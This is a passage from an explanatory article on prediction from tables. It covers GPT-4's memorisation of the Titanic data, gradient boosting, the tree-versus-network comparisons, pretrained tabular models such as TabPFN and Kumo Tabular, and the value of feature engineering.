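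- They gave all of a passenger's details except one that was nearly unique, such as the name, and asked for the missing value.

Both models passed all three tests. A model can't guess a passenger's full name or ticket number from general patterns, so success means it saw the file in training. Four of five open-weight language models could also continue the file's opening rows, but only Gemma 2 could clearly do so from random places in the file.

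Bordt and colleagues then measured how memorisation affects accuracy. They gave GPT-4 20 labelled passengers as examples and asked it to predict the fates of others. It was right 96% of the time, against 79% for a linear model and 80% for boosted trees. When they altered some digits slightly and disguised the names and passenger numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 82%. Disguising a name may also hide the passenger's title, but the title adds only about one percentage point of accuracy, so it can't account for the 14-point drop. When they removed the column names and turned all values into numbers, accuracy fell to 65%, which suggests that much of the remaining skill depended on the meaning of words like "sex" and "class".

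Spaceship Titanic is a newer Kaggle data set, released in 2022, about invented passengers on an invented ship. Neither model showed any sign of having memorised it. On the five tables that showed no sign of memorisation, GPT-4 never beat the linear model, and small changes to the data made no clear difference.

A model can also learn the patterns in a table without memorizing its rows. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) had the models generate Titanic passengers without showing them any examples. The correlations between columns in the generated data closely matched those in the real data. A language model may therefore have already learned that women in first class mostly survived, even if it has memorized none of their individual records.

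Beijbom's language network had learned from general text, which may have included accounts of the Titanic and its passengers, and he didn't test for that. His result of 80.1% shows that learned features can match designed ones on this table, but it doesn't show whether the network inferred what "Master" implies or had been trained on text containing some of the names.

### How many passengers would be enough?

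The Titanic data can show why a particular feature helps one kind of model, because people can check each case by hand. They also give fairly strong evidence that information from other rows can matter. A gain of 35 correct predictions over "women survive" would pass the paired test unless more than 300 of the 418 predictions had changed.

The data can't decide whether a network needs someone to supply titles and family sizes, because the differences at stake are about half a point. If a feature changes 7% of predictions, as in the example with 30 changes, a true gain of half a point reaches two standard errors only when the number of test passengers is about

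$$0.07 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 11{,}000.$$

The two Titanic files together contain 1,309 passengers. No one seems to have published a careful test on the Titanic data, in 2025 or 2026, of a network pretrained on tables. Researchers in this area mostly compare methods across many tables, where a small advantage can show up consistently.

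## Why did decision trees beat neural networks on tables?

Gradient-boosted trees kept beating neural networks on tables for about a decade after networks had taken over image recognition. Trees suit tables because they treat each column separately and can fit abrupt changes. The evidence comes from tests that each cover dozens of data sets. By 2025, networks trained from scratch had caught up, though they needed more computing time.

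### Gradient boosting in two rounds

A decision tree sorts rows into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about single columns, and makes the same prediction for every row in a leaf. Gradient boosting starts with a crude prediction and adds trees one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

Suppose the task is to predict how many bikes people hire at different hours of the day. The numbers are invented, and each tree splits the data only once.

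| Hour | Bikes hired | First prediction | Error | After tree 1 | Error | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50 | −40 | 20 | −10 | 29 |
| 6 | 30 | 50 | −20 | 20 | +10 | 29 |
| 8 | 90 | 50 | +40 | 65 | +25 | 74 |
| 13 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 65 | −15 | 74 |
| 17 | 100 | 50 | +50 | 65 | +35 | 74 |
| 23 | 20 | 50 | −30 | 65 | −45 | 20 |

The first prediction is the average, 50. The first tree tries every possible cut-off and keeps the one that reduces the total squared error most, which lies between 6 and 8 o'clock. The average error is −30 before the cut and +15 after it, so the tree adds those amounts to the predictions. The second tree does the same with the remaining errors. It cuts between 17 and 23 o'clock, adding 9 before the cut and subtracting 45 after it. The total squared error falls from 7,000 to 4,300 and then to 1,870. A third tree would start to correct the midday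 dip.

Real programs use deeper trees and usually add only a fraction η of each correction:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x),$$

where *h<sub>m</sub>* is the new tree and *F<sub>m</sub>* is the prediction after *m* trees. Smaller steps need more trees, often hundreds or thousands, but usually overfit less. The method is called "gradient" boosting because, for squared error, the remaining error points in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For other losses, each tree fits the corresponding gradient instead.

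### Trees learn features too

A deeper tree combines columns. On the Titanic data, it might ask whether a passenger was female, then whether she travelled in third class, then whether her family had more than four members. The leaf at the end acts as a feature that equals one for passengers with all three properties and zero for everyone else. A whole tree is a weighted sum of such features:

$$h(x) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}[x \in R_j],$$

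where *R<sub>j</sub>* is the group of rows that reach leaf *j*. This resembles Wilson's formula for a neural network, because training chooses both the weights and the features.

Trees and neural networks both learn features, so the trees' success doesn't show that hand-engineered features are better than learned ones. A tree's learned features are its leaves, each defined by thresholds on individual columns, while a unit in the first layer of an ordinary network responds to a weighted sum of all the columns.

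### The 2022 comparison

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four kinds of network on 45 data sets. They chose tables with columns of different kinds and dropped those on which a linear model predicted nearly as well as more flexible models. They also excluded games such as chess and poker, where the rules determine the answer. Training sets had at most 10,000 rows in the main tests.

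Each method has settings to choose before training, such as the depth of the trees or the size of a network's layers. The researchers tried about 400 random combinations per method and data set, and kept whichever did best on held-out validation rows. The trees won on average, however many combinations the researchers allowed, and also trained faster. The gap was narrower on tables with only numeric columns, but most of it remained, even though many people had blamed the networks' weakness on columns of categories, such as ports or job titles.

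To find out why, Grinsztajn and colleagues altered the numeric classification tables in ways that should help or hurt one side.

### Abrupt patterns

Their first explanation is that networks prefer functions that change gradually. To test this, they replaced each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar rows:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, y_j}{\sum_j K(x_i, x_j)},$$

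where the weight *K* is larger for more similar rows. This blurs fine detail in the training labels. The test labels stayed as they were. A little blurring clearly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks', which suggests that the trees had been using detail that the networks had never learned.

On a table of electricity prices, a random forest with default settings reached 85% accuracy using the two most important columns, while a network reached 80%. The forest had picked up irregular changes over time that the network had missed. A tree can place a jump between any two neighbouring values, as the first tree did between 6 and 8 o'clock. A network can approximate a jump too, but Grinsztajn and colleagues found it hard, though not impossible, to get one to learn these patterns by changing its settings.

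### Useless columns

The second explanation is that useless columns do more harm to ordinary networks than to trees. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed columns, starting with the least important. Boosted trees lost little accuracy even with half of the columns gone. Trees trained only on the removed columns did poorly, so most of those columns held little information and were not just duplicates of better ones.

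Removing the columns that a random forest ranked as least informative narrowed the gap between the trees and a ResNet, a simple neural network with connections that skip layers. Adding columns of random numbers widened the gap. The second test is more convincing because the random forest's ranking in the first might have favoured columns that suit trees.

A tree can ignore a useless column by never splitting on it. An ordinary network starts with random weights on every column and has to learn from examples which weights to shrink. Another network, the FT-Transformer, handled useless columns better. It first turns each column into its own list of numbers, then combines them.

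### Mixing the columns

The third explanation is that ordinary networks ignore the fact that each column has its own meaning. The test for this was to rotate the data, which here means mixing the columns and has nothing to do with turning a picture. With two columns, age and fare, a rotation by 45° gives

$$u = \frac{\text{age} + \text{fare}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{fare} - \text{age}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

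No information is lost, since age is still (*u* − *v*)/√2. But a tree that could test whether age is above 40 with a single cut now has to approximate a diagonal line with a staircase of cuts on *u* and *v*.

An ordinary network hardly notices. If its first layer multiplies the columns *x* by a table of weights *W*, and a rotation *R* turns *x* into *Rx*, then the weights *WR*<sup>⊤</sup> give exactly the same result as before:

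$$(W R^\top)(R x) = W x.$$

The random starting weights favour no direction, so training is about as likely to find one solution as the other.

Randomly rotating all the columns reversed the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees and the ResNet ahead of the FT-Transformer. The ResNet's accuracy stayed about the same, while the other methods got worse. The trees' lead therefore depended on having the columns as people recorded them. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the methods other than the ResNet lost less accuracy because there was less useless information to mix in.

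They connect this to a result Andrew Ng proved in 2004. For any learning method unaffected by rotating the data, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Suppose only one column out of 100 matters. A method that considers columns separately has to pick one of 100 candidates, which takes about seven yes-or-no answers. A method that treats all directions alike has to find one direction in a 100-dimensional space, which takes 99 numbers to specify. Ng's result applies to the worst case, so it doesn't establish how many rows a network needs on a typical table.

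### Why success with images did not carry over

Mixing all the pixels of a photograph in this way would ruin a convolutional network too, because the network relies on how the pixels are arranged. The squares of a chessboard also have a fixed arrangement, and the same kinds of piece can stand on most of them. So in both cases people could build a useful assumption about the arrangement into the architecture and let the network learn the rest.

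Adjacent columns in a table are rarely related in the way adjacent pixels are. Age and fare, for example, have different units and ranges, and a filter that detects something useful in "age, fare" would make no sense if applied to "fare, port". Each filter can learn from thousands of patches in a single photograph, but a first-layer weight gets only one example from each row of a table, and many tables have only a few thousand rows. What a network learns from one table is also harder to reuse on another, since the two may have no columns in common.

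### Does the choice of method matter much?

In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023), McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues argued that people had paid too much attention to whether neural networks or boosted trees perform better. They ran 19 methods on 176 classification data sets, with up to 30 combinations of settings each. Nearly every method came first on at least one data set and last on at least one other.

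They then compared how much a prediction improved from trying both families with default settings and taking the better one, and from tuning CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, alone with 30 random trials. Tuning made more difference than the choice of family on only about a third of the data sets, so the result supports a weaker claim than the paper's statement that the debate is "overemphasized".

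Boosted trees also stayed ahead on average. On the 98 data sets that nearly all methods could finish, CatBoost had an average rank of 5.5, against 7.7 for a ResNet, the best of the networks trained from scratch. Trees did especially well on irregular tables, such as those with very skewed columns.

The two studies differ on how data set size affects the gap between trees and neural networks. McElfresh and colleagues found that trees did relatively better on larger data sets. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the gap usually shrank when they increased the training rows from 10,000 to 50,000. Their method isolates the effect of size better because they changed only the number of rows within the same tables, while McElfresh's larger tables may have differed from the smaller ones in other ways. However, few of Grinsztajn's tables were large enough for this test.

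### How networks caught up

The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) tested the methods more thoroughly and on more carefully chosen data. It kept only 51 of 1,053 data sets from 14 earlier benchmarks. The rest were duplicates, came from images or other non-tabular data, did not represent a real prediction task, or failed another criterion. Only 12 of the data sets in Grinsztajn's benchmark and 13 in McElfresh's were kept.

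The team tested most methods with one default combination of settings and 200 random ones. For each combination, they trained eight models, each with a different eighth of the training rows held out, and averaged the eight models' predictions. They rated each method in three ways: with its default settings, with the combination that did best on the held-out rows, and with an ensemble, which is a weighted average of the predictions from several combinations.

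One version of the leaderboard gives these Elo ratings, where a default random forest has 1000. The times are for the whole search, per 1,000 rows:

| Method | Type | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Network | 1246 | 1349 | 1569 | 109 minutes |
| TabM | Network | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 | 55 minutes |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 7 minutes |
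| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 28 minutes |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 12 minutes |
| TorchMLP | Plain network | 1067 | 1223 | 1334 | 48 minutes |

CatBoost still led with tuning alone, as it had in 2023. When ensembling was added, RealMLP and TabM matched or slightly beat the best tree models. RealMLP led LightGBM by 37 points, so it would win about 55% of their comparisons, and the margins of error overlap.

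RealMLP overtook the trees only once its ensemble included at least 25 combinations. The full ensemble took about ten seconds to predict 1,000 rows, while a single tuned CatBoost took less than a tenth of a second. TabM ran on a graphics processor and the other models in the table ran on ordinary processors, so the times are only roughly comparable. *TabArena* found that an ensemble of all the methods beat each method alone, so someone who only wants the best prediction can combine trees and networks.

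### Why averaging helps networks

Averaging helps when models make different mistakes. If *k* models each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging 32 models cuts the variance almost in half if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by only about 10% if the correlation is 0.9. Ensembling raised RealMLP's rating by 220 points and CatBoost's by 14, so different versions of RealMLP probably make more varied mistakes than different versions of CatBoost. Boosted trees already add up many small models, which may leave less to gain from ensembling. That can't be the whole reason for CatBoost's small gain, because LightGBM also uses boosted trees and gained 82 points.

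TabM builds the averaging into a single network. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, describe how it imitates 32 small networks that share most of their weights. Network *i* multiplies the shared weight from input *b* to unit *a* by two numbers of its own:

$$W^{(i)}_{ab} = s^{(i)}_a\, W_{ab}\, r^{(i)}_b.$$

In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 units, the networks share 262,144 weights, and each adds only 1,536 numbers of its own.

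The researchers developed this design in stages and tested each stage on 46 data sets. Averaging 32 separately trained networks already beat the FT-Transformer. Training the 32 together worked better, because training could stop when their average performed best rather than when each network did. Sharing the weights improved the results again, apparently because it limits overfitting. The individual networks are weak and overfitted, but their average predicts well. Even the best of the 32 is no better than an ordinary network. Gorishniy and colleagues compare this to boosted trees, which also combine many simple models.

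### Better networks for columns

Ensembling alone did not close the gap. In the table above, the plain network reached only 1334 with full tuning and ensembling, about 100 points below CatBoost with its default settings. With the same tuning and ensembling, RealMLP rated 235 points higher than the plain network, so the network itself also had to improve.

Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, built RealMLP from many small changes to a plain network. Léo Grinsztajn had led the 2022 study, and several of the changes seem to address the weaknesses it found:

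- **Abrupt patterns:** each numeric column passes through its own small network of cosine waves, which makes rapid changes easier to learn.
- **Useless columns:** the network multiplies each column by a learned number, which training can shrink towards zero. These numbers learn faster than the other weights.
- **The meaning of columns:** both steps handle columns separately before mixing them, so rotating the data would now make a difference.

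RealMLP also limits extreme values, which may help with the skewed columns that gave networks trouble in McElfresh's study. It subtracts the column's median, divides by the distance between the quartiles and applies

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + (x/3)^2}},$$

which keeps every result between −3 and 3. The highest fare in the Titanic data, about 512, is almost 22 quartile distances above the median. After this step it becomes 2.97, so it can no longer dwarf the other fares.

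Holzmüller and colleagues found that other changes, such as those to the training procedure, contributed at least as much to the improvement as the changes to the architecture. They chose the default settings using 118 data sets and then tested them on 90 others, where RealMLP was competitive with boosted trees. On Grinsztajn's benchmark, RealMLP did about as well as CatBoost at predicting numbers but was still behind at classification.

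*Beyond IID* (2026) repeated the comparison on 142 data sets, some with up to a million training rows. RealMLP again gained a lot from tuning and ensembling, this time with only 25 combinations of settings tried. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, boosted trees and networks trained from scratch outperformed the pretrained networks that now lead on small tables.

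## What changed when table models were pretrained?

Boosted trees and ordinary networks are trained from scratch on each new table. A tabular foundation model is a network pretrained on many other tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the remaining labels, usually without changing its weights. These models now lead the rankings on small and medium-sized tables, and most were pretrained only on synthetic tables.

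### Practising on artificial tables

TabPFN, first published in 2022 and now developed by the company Prior Labs, established the method. The last three letters stand for "prior-data fitted network", where a prior is a set of assumptions about which patterns are likely before seeing any data. It works in three steps:

1. A program invents a table. It picks a random rule for how the columns depend on each other, generates rows, and chooses one column as the label.
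2. The network receives this table with some of the labels hidden, and training adjusts the weights to predict them better. The program then invents another table, and this repeats millions of times.
3. Training stops. A user supplies a real table, and the network predicts its missing labels in a single pass.

*NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the table generator, which draws a random graph of causes and effects, gives the starting points random values, and passes these through random functions to the rest of the graph. Some points become columns and others stay hidden, so a feature can be a cause of the label, an effect of it, or neither.

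The program then adds common flaws of real tables, such as a laboratory value that is recorded only for patients with a particular diagnosis. Finally, it uses a small group of decision trees to predict the label. If the predictions aren't reliably better than guessing the average, the program replaces the table, since it probably contains nothing to learn. The largest Kumo Tabular classifier was pretrained on about 138 million tables.

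### The link to Bayesian prediction

For yes-or-no labels and other categories, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\right],$$

where *D* is the set of labelled rows, *x* is a row whose label *y* is hidden, and *q<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The average is over all the tables that the generator might produce.

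For example, suppose the artificial tables have no features and list only whether each person survived. The generator picks each table's survival rate at random, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The network is given two survivors and one death, and has to predict whether a fourth person survived. The fourth person survives in 60% of the tables that begin this way, so predicting 0.6 gives the lowest average loss.

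If the generator instead uses only survival rates of 10% and 90%, equally often, two survivors out of three make the 90% rate nine times as likely as the 10% rate. The best prediction is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The three labelled rows are the same as before, but the prediction changes because the artificial tables are different.

Statisticians call this ideal answer the posterior predictive distribution:

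$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, g)\, p(g \mid D)\, dg,$$

where *g* is one possible process for generating the table. Each process makes its own prediction, which counts in proportion to how probable that process is given the labelled rows. Calculating this directly is impractical for a rich set of processes. The network learns to approximate the answer in one pass, and, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes, it does no training on the new table.

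The ideal answer is ideal only for tables from the generator. If real tables follow patterns that the generator rarely or never produces, the theory does not guarantee accurate predictions, so the models still need testing on real data.

### Where the designer's knowledge went

Columns change from one table to the next, so none of the network's weights belongs to a particular column, such as age or fare. The network mostly learns how to learn from tables. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Google Research in which about 403 million of the 409 million weights are in the part that compares rows with each other. The paper cites theoretical work suggesting that such layers can carry out the steps of a fitting procedure in a single pass.

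In Wilson's formula for an ordinary network, a row's features depend on the row and the trained weights. In a pretrained table model, they also depend on the labelled rows, so the same passenger could have different features in two tables.

People still build assumptions about the data into the network, but now mostly by choosing the artificial tables it is pretrained on. Kumo Tabular's generator includes tree-like functions, which produce abrupt jumps, and it makes some labels depend on only a few columns. Networks trained from scratch had trouble with both abrupt jumps and useless columns. A network can learn to handle them by pretraining on many tables that contain them.

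It is harder to say how much a better generator improves predictions. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Mah and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on a much larger and more diverse collection of artificial tables than the first Mitra. *LimiX-2* (2026) lists TabArena ratings of 1768 Elo for Mitra-v2 and 1315 for the first Mitra. But Mitra-v2 also handles larger tables and uses a better training procedure. When Qu and colleagues tested their new generator by itself in short training runs, it helped only slightly. Their largest gain came from a later stage of training that combined longer tables with several new kinds of realistic flaws.

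Pretraining can also work with tasks other than predicting one chosen column. LimiX-2, which is among the strongest current models, was trained to fill in hidden feature values as well as hidden labels.

TabFM, Kumo Tabular, LimiX-2 and Mitra-v2 were trained only on artificial tables, so they can't have memorised benchmark rows, which is what inflated GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic data. Their developers can still make design choices that happen to suit a benchmark. Qu and colleagues used parts of three of their eight benchmarks to guide development, but their model also came first on the other five.

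### From 1,000 rows to a million

The technical report *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists the size of table that each version supports:

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The main obstacle was the amount of computation needed for attention, the step in which a transformer compares items with each other. A table with 1,000 rows and 100 columns has 100,000 cells, so comparing every cell with every other takes 10 billion comparisons. TabPFN-v2 compares cells only within the same row or column, which takes about 110 million.

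TabICL, a rival model from 2025, first compresses each row into one list of numbers and then compares whole rows, which takes only a million comparisons per layer for the same table. The compression step adds some computation, but designers can make it grow in proportion to the number of rows. TabFM uses this design, and *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) describes how TabPFN-3 also went back to one list per row. *TabICLv2* presented a second version of TabICL, with a more diverse table generator and an attention step changed to work better on large tables.

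A table model may accept a million rows even if it was pretrained only on much shorter tables. The longest pretraining tables had 16,384 rows for TabFM and 60,000 for Kumo Tabular. When a data set has more than 200,000 training rows, Kumo Tabular draws random samples of 200,000 rows and averages the resulting predictions.

### Current results on TabArena

Pretrained models now have a large lead over tuned trees on *TabArena*, whose maintainers keep adding new models to its leaderboard. These ratings are from the TabPFN-3.5 report. The trees and RealMLP have full tuning and ensembling, while the pretrained models use their default settings:

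| Method | Type | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 1866 | 2 seconds |
| TabFM | Pretrained | 1780 | 17 seconds |
| TabPFN-3 | Pretrained | 1631 | 1 second |
| TabICLv2 | Pretrained | 1565 | 1 second |
| RealMLP | Network trained from scratch | 1474 | 49 minutes |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1404 | 7 minutes |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1394 | 22 minutes |
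| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1352 | 12 minutes |

For pretrained models, the training times cover processing the labelled rows but not the original pretraining. The older methods have lower ratings than in the earlier table, probably because the comparison now includes stronger methods.

TabPFN-3.5 leads LightGBM by 462 points, so it would win about 93% of their comparisons, but the difference in error is less dramatic. Switching to the best method for each data set would reduce TabPFN-3.5's error by 7% on average and LightGBM's by 16%, which suggests that TabPFN-3.5's error is very roughly a tenth lower.

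Newer models have since overtaken TabPFN-3.5. In October 2026 the largest Kumo Tabular model had an Elo of 1962 and LimiX-2 had 1952. The two were practically tied, with Kumo Tabular winning 49% of their direct comparisons, but Kumo Tabular made predictions about 36 times faster. All three sizes of Kumo Tabular were more than 300 points above the best tuned trees and networks trained from scratch.

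Results are similar on a benchmark run by the company Neuralk-AI, where recent pretrained models win about 83% of comparisons, according to a commentary on it, *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. But both benchmarks use random splits, which many real applications don't resemble.

### Predicting for new groups and later dates

A random split suits IID (independent and identically distributed) data, in which the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people using the same card payment records. Alice wants to find past frauds that nobody noticed. The payments she has to check come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split is a fair test. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, which trains on earlier payments and tests on later ones. A random split would let his model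 learn from payments made after the ones it has to classify.

A grouped split keeps related rows together in either the training set or the test set. If a hospital chain wants a model that will work in hospitals it hasn't opened yet, the test set should contain only hospitals that are missing from the training set. With a random split, every hospital would appear in both sets, and a model could score well by learning patterns specific to each hospital.

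*Beyond IID* introduced a benchmark called BeyondArena in June 2026. Of its 142 data sets, 103 use random splits, 21 temporal and 18 grouped. The paper compared three open pretrained models with eight others, including boosted trees, RealMLP and TabM.

The pretrained models were significantly better than all the others on half of the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best other model on another fifth. They did worse than trees and networks trained from scratch when the data were grouped or the table had more than 100,000 training rows. Several of the researchers had helped develop TabPFN or TabICL, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

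The pretrained models also did poorly on temporal splits, but data set size seems to explain most of that. Among the temporal data sets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. When the team accounted for several properties at once, only large size and grouped splits had a significant effect.

Grouped data, such as patient records from several hospitals, may be difficult because most generators make tables in which the hidden rows come from the same source as the labelled ones, so the network is never trained to predict for a new hospital. Someone tuning boosted trees can hold out whole hospitals and choose settings that work on unfamiliar ones, but using a pretrained model with default settings skips that step.

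### How far newer models have narrowed the gaps

Prior Labs responded partly by changing the artificial tables used to train TabPFN-3.5, adding some in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows. The company then tested the model on BeyondArena's grouped data sets, with and without a column naming each row's group. The benchmark normally removes this column from data sets where labels vary within a group.

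| Grouped data sets | Group column | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-3.5 | Rank of TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 rows | Removed | 1139 | 1240 | 6th |
| Up to 100,000 rows | Included | 1176 | 1288 | 1st |
| All sizes | Removed | 1078 | 1187 | 9th |
| All sizes | Included | 1108 | 1267 | 4th |

The new version gained about 100 points even without the group column, but it reached first place only with it. A test hospital's name never appears among the labelled rows, so the model can't look up its typical outcome. The column may help by showing which labelled rows belong together. Prior Labs argues that including it is fairer, since tuned models already benefit from grouped validation. However, the company tested the column's effect on other models only at their default settings, so tuned trees might gain from it too.

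TabPFN-3.5 matched the best older methods on temporal data with up to 100,000 rows. On larger tables, tuned networks trained from scratch still outperformed it.

Kumo Tabular has since taken first place overall on BeyondArena, with an Elo of 1426 against 1376 for TabPFN-3.5. But it ranks fourth on grouped splits, behind tuned and ensembled versions of RealMLP, TabM and LightGBM. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows, it ranks ninth, and seven of the eight entries above it are tuned trees or networks trained from scratch. *Beyond Foundation Models* (November 2026), a paper on tuning, also found that LightGBM with features from *TabPrep* beat Kumo Tabular on grouped and large data sets.

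### Designed encodings inside the network

Before TabPFN-3.5 compares any cells, it turns each value into a longer list of numbers, using two formulas that people designed.

The first uses Fourier terms, which are sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Kong and colleagues write them for a value *v* as

$$\gamma(v) = [\cos(2\pi\omega_1 v),\ \sin(2\pi\omega_1 v),\ \ldots,\ \cos(2\pi\omega_{32} v),\ \sin(2\pi\omega_{32} v)].$$

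People chose to use waves, and pretraining sets their 32 frequencies *ω*. The waves make small differences easier to detect. Suppose a column stores 300 towns as the numbers 1 to 300. After rescaling to a standard spread, neighbouring codes differ by only about 0.01, although the towns may have nothing in common. With a frequency of 10, the sine term is 0 at 0.50 and 0.59 at 0.51, so the network can tell the two towns apart. RealMLP's cosine waves serve a similar purpose.

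The second encoding is the value's rank within its column:

$$u(v) = \frac{(\text{labelled values below } v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{labelled values equal to } v)}{\text{number of labelled rows}}.$$

Here are five invented fares:

| Fare | Rescaled to a standard spread | Base-10 logarithm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.53 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| 8 | −0.53 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 13 | −0.50 | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| 26 | −0.44 | 1.41 | 0.7 |
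| 512 | 2.00 | 2.71 | 0.9 |

Ordinary rescaling leaves four of the fares close together because the fifth is so large, but the ranks stay evenly spaced. Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranks, because the formula depends only on how many values lie below each fare, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The same is true of any other transformation that preserves the order.

Boosted trees always had this advantage, since a tree only needs a cut-off somewhere between two neighbouring values. But ranks lose information about distance, so the step from 26 to 512 looks the same as the step from 7 to 8. TabPFN-3.5 therefore also receives the rescaled value.

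The rank is both a hand-engineered feature and a cross-row feature. The Fourier terms are partly designed and partly learned. After adding these encodings, Prior Labs dropped several preprocessing transformations that earlier versions used. The new version is also larger and trained on different tables, so its higher rating doesn't show how much the encodings contribute.

### Names and other text

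Most of these models accept only numbers, so another program first has to convert names, addresses and job titles. A simple method called TF-IDF gives each word its own column and gives rare words more weight. In its basic form, the weight is

$$\text{times the word appears in the entry} \times \log\frac{\text{number of entries}}{\text{entries containing the word}}.$$

"Master" appears in 40 of the 891 labelled Titanic passengers' names and "Mr" in 517, so "Master" gets a weight of 3.10 and "Mr" a weight of 0.54 (using natural logarithms). This works for common titles, but not for "Dona", which is missing from the labelled file.

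A language model can instead turn each entry into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It may place "Dona" near other titles for women because it learned from a large amount of other text. This brings in outside knowledge, as a person does when designing a feature by hand.

The 2026 benchmark STRABLE compares combinations of text converters and table models on 108 tables that contain text. TF-IDF generally did better there than a small language model, and *TabPFN-3.5* suggests this is because most of the entries are short. *Beyond IID* found nearly the opposite, with a much larger language model beating TF-IDF on short text and TF-IDF usually winning when entries averaged more than 50 characters. The two studies used different language models and different tables, so text length can't be the whole explanation.

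With TF-IDF, TabPFN-3.5 beat all the combinations in the original STRABLE study. Two commercial versions that read the text directly did better, but Prior Labs keeps their method secret. Kumo Tabular has since taken first place using a converter called TILE. Its median score was 0.833, against 0.819 for the runner-up, Causilo, another pretrained model that used the same converter. The gap is small, but Kumo Tabular won on 95 of the 108 tables.

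In one comparison, the choice of table model mattered more than the choice of converter. Qu and colleagues ran Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 with five converters each. On tables where the task was to predict a number, the median share of variation that Kumo Tabular explained changed by less than one percentage point between converters, while the share TabPFN-3.5 explained changed by three points. Kumo Tabular outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on at least 96 of the 108 tables with every converter.

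## Does feature engineering still improve predictions on tables?

Feature engineering still improves predictions on many tables, but the gain depends on the model and on where the features come from. Automatically adding ratios, group averages and similar columns helps boosted trees a lot, but the newest pretrained models gain little from it on small tables. Features based on what the columns mean have improved even those models.

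### Expert features in Kaggle contests

Most benchmarks for tables give every model the same lightly cleaned columns, which leaves out much of the work practitioners do. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) measured how much that work matters in ten Kaggle contests from 2013 to 2019. For each contest, they rebuilt the features from one high-ranking solution. They then trained seven models, including boosted trees and neural networks, with and without those features. Kaggle scored the predictions on hidden test rows.

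On average, expert features raised a model's position on the leaderboard more than tuning its settings or switching to another model did. This was true of both networks and trees. In a 2019 contest on payment fraud, for example, the best single model beat 66% of entrants when given the standard columns and 99% when given expert features. Most of the experts' features used categories, such as by averaging a number within each category. The experts rarely transformed a single column, for instance by taking its logarithm.

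Leaderboard positions can make a gain look larger than it is, because many entrants submit nearly identical solutions and a tiny improvement can move an entry past hundreds of them. The experiments were also too large to repeat, so the results have no error bars.

Some of the features depended on information that many real applications lack. Kaggle gives contestants the test rows without their labels. The chosen solutions to six of the contests used those rows, for example to count how often each category occurs. In two contests, the experts' features helped the best single model only when the researchers included the test rows in these calculations.

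### Features that CatBoost makes itself

CatBoost was the strongest of the seven models with the standard columns, but XGBoost did about as well on average with expert features. Tschalzev and colleagues explain that CatBoost already builds some of these features during training, so it had less to gain from adding them by hand.

The main one is target encoding, which uses a category's average outcome. That average is unreliable when the category has few rows, so most versions pull it towards the overall average:

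$$\text{TE}(c) = \frac{n_c\,\bar{y}_c + \alpha\,\bar{y}}{n_c + \alpha}.$$

Here *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of rows in category *c*, *ȳ<sub>c</sub>* is their average outcome, *ȳ* is the overall average, and α sets how strongly the category's value is pulled toward *ȳ*. Suppose 20% of all borrowers default and α is 10. A town with three borrowers, all of whom defaulted, gets (3 + 2)/13 = 0.38 instead of 1. A town with 300 borrowers, half of whom defaulted, gets (150 + 2)/310 = 0.49, so it now ranks as riskier.

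CatBoost puts the training rows in a random order and computes each row's average from earlier rows only, which keeps a row's own label out of its feature. It also counts how often categories occur and combines categories, so "nurse" and "Leeds" can become "nurse in Leeds", with its own average.

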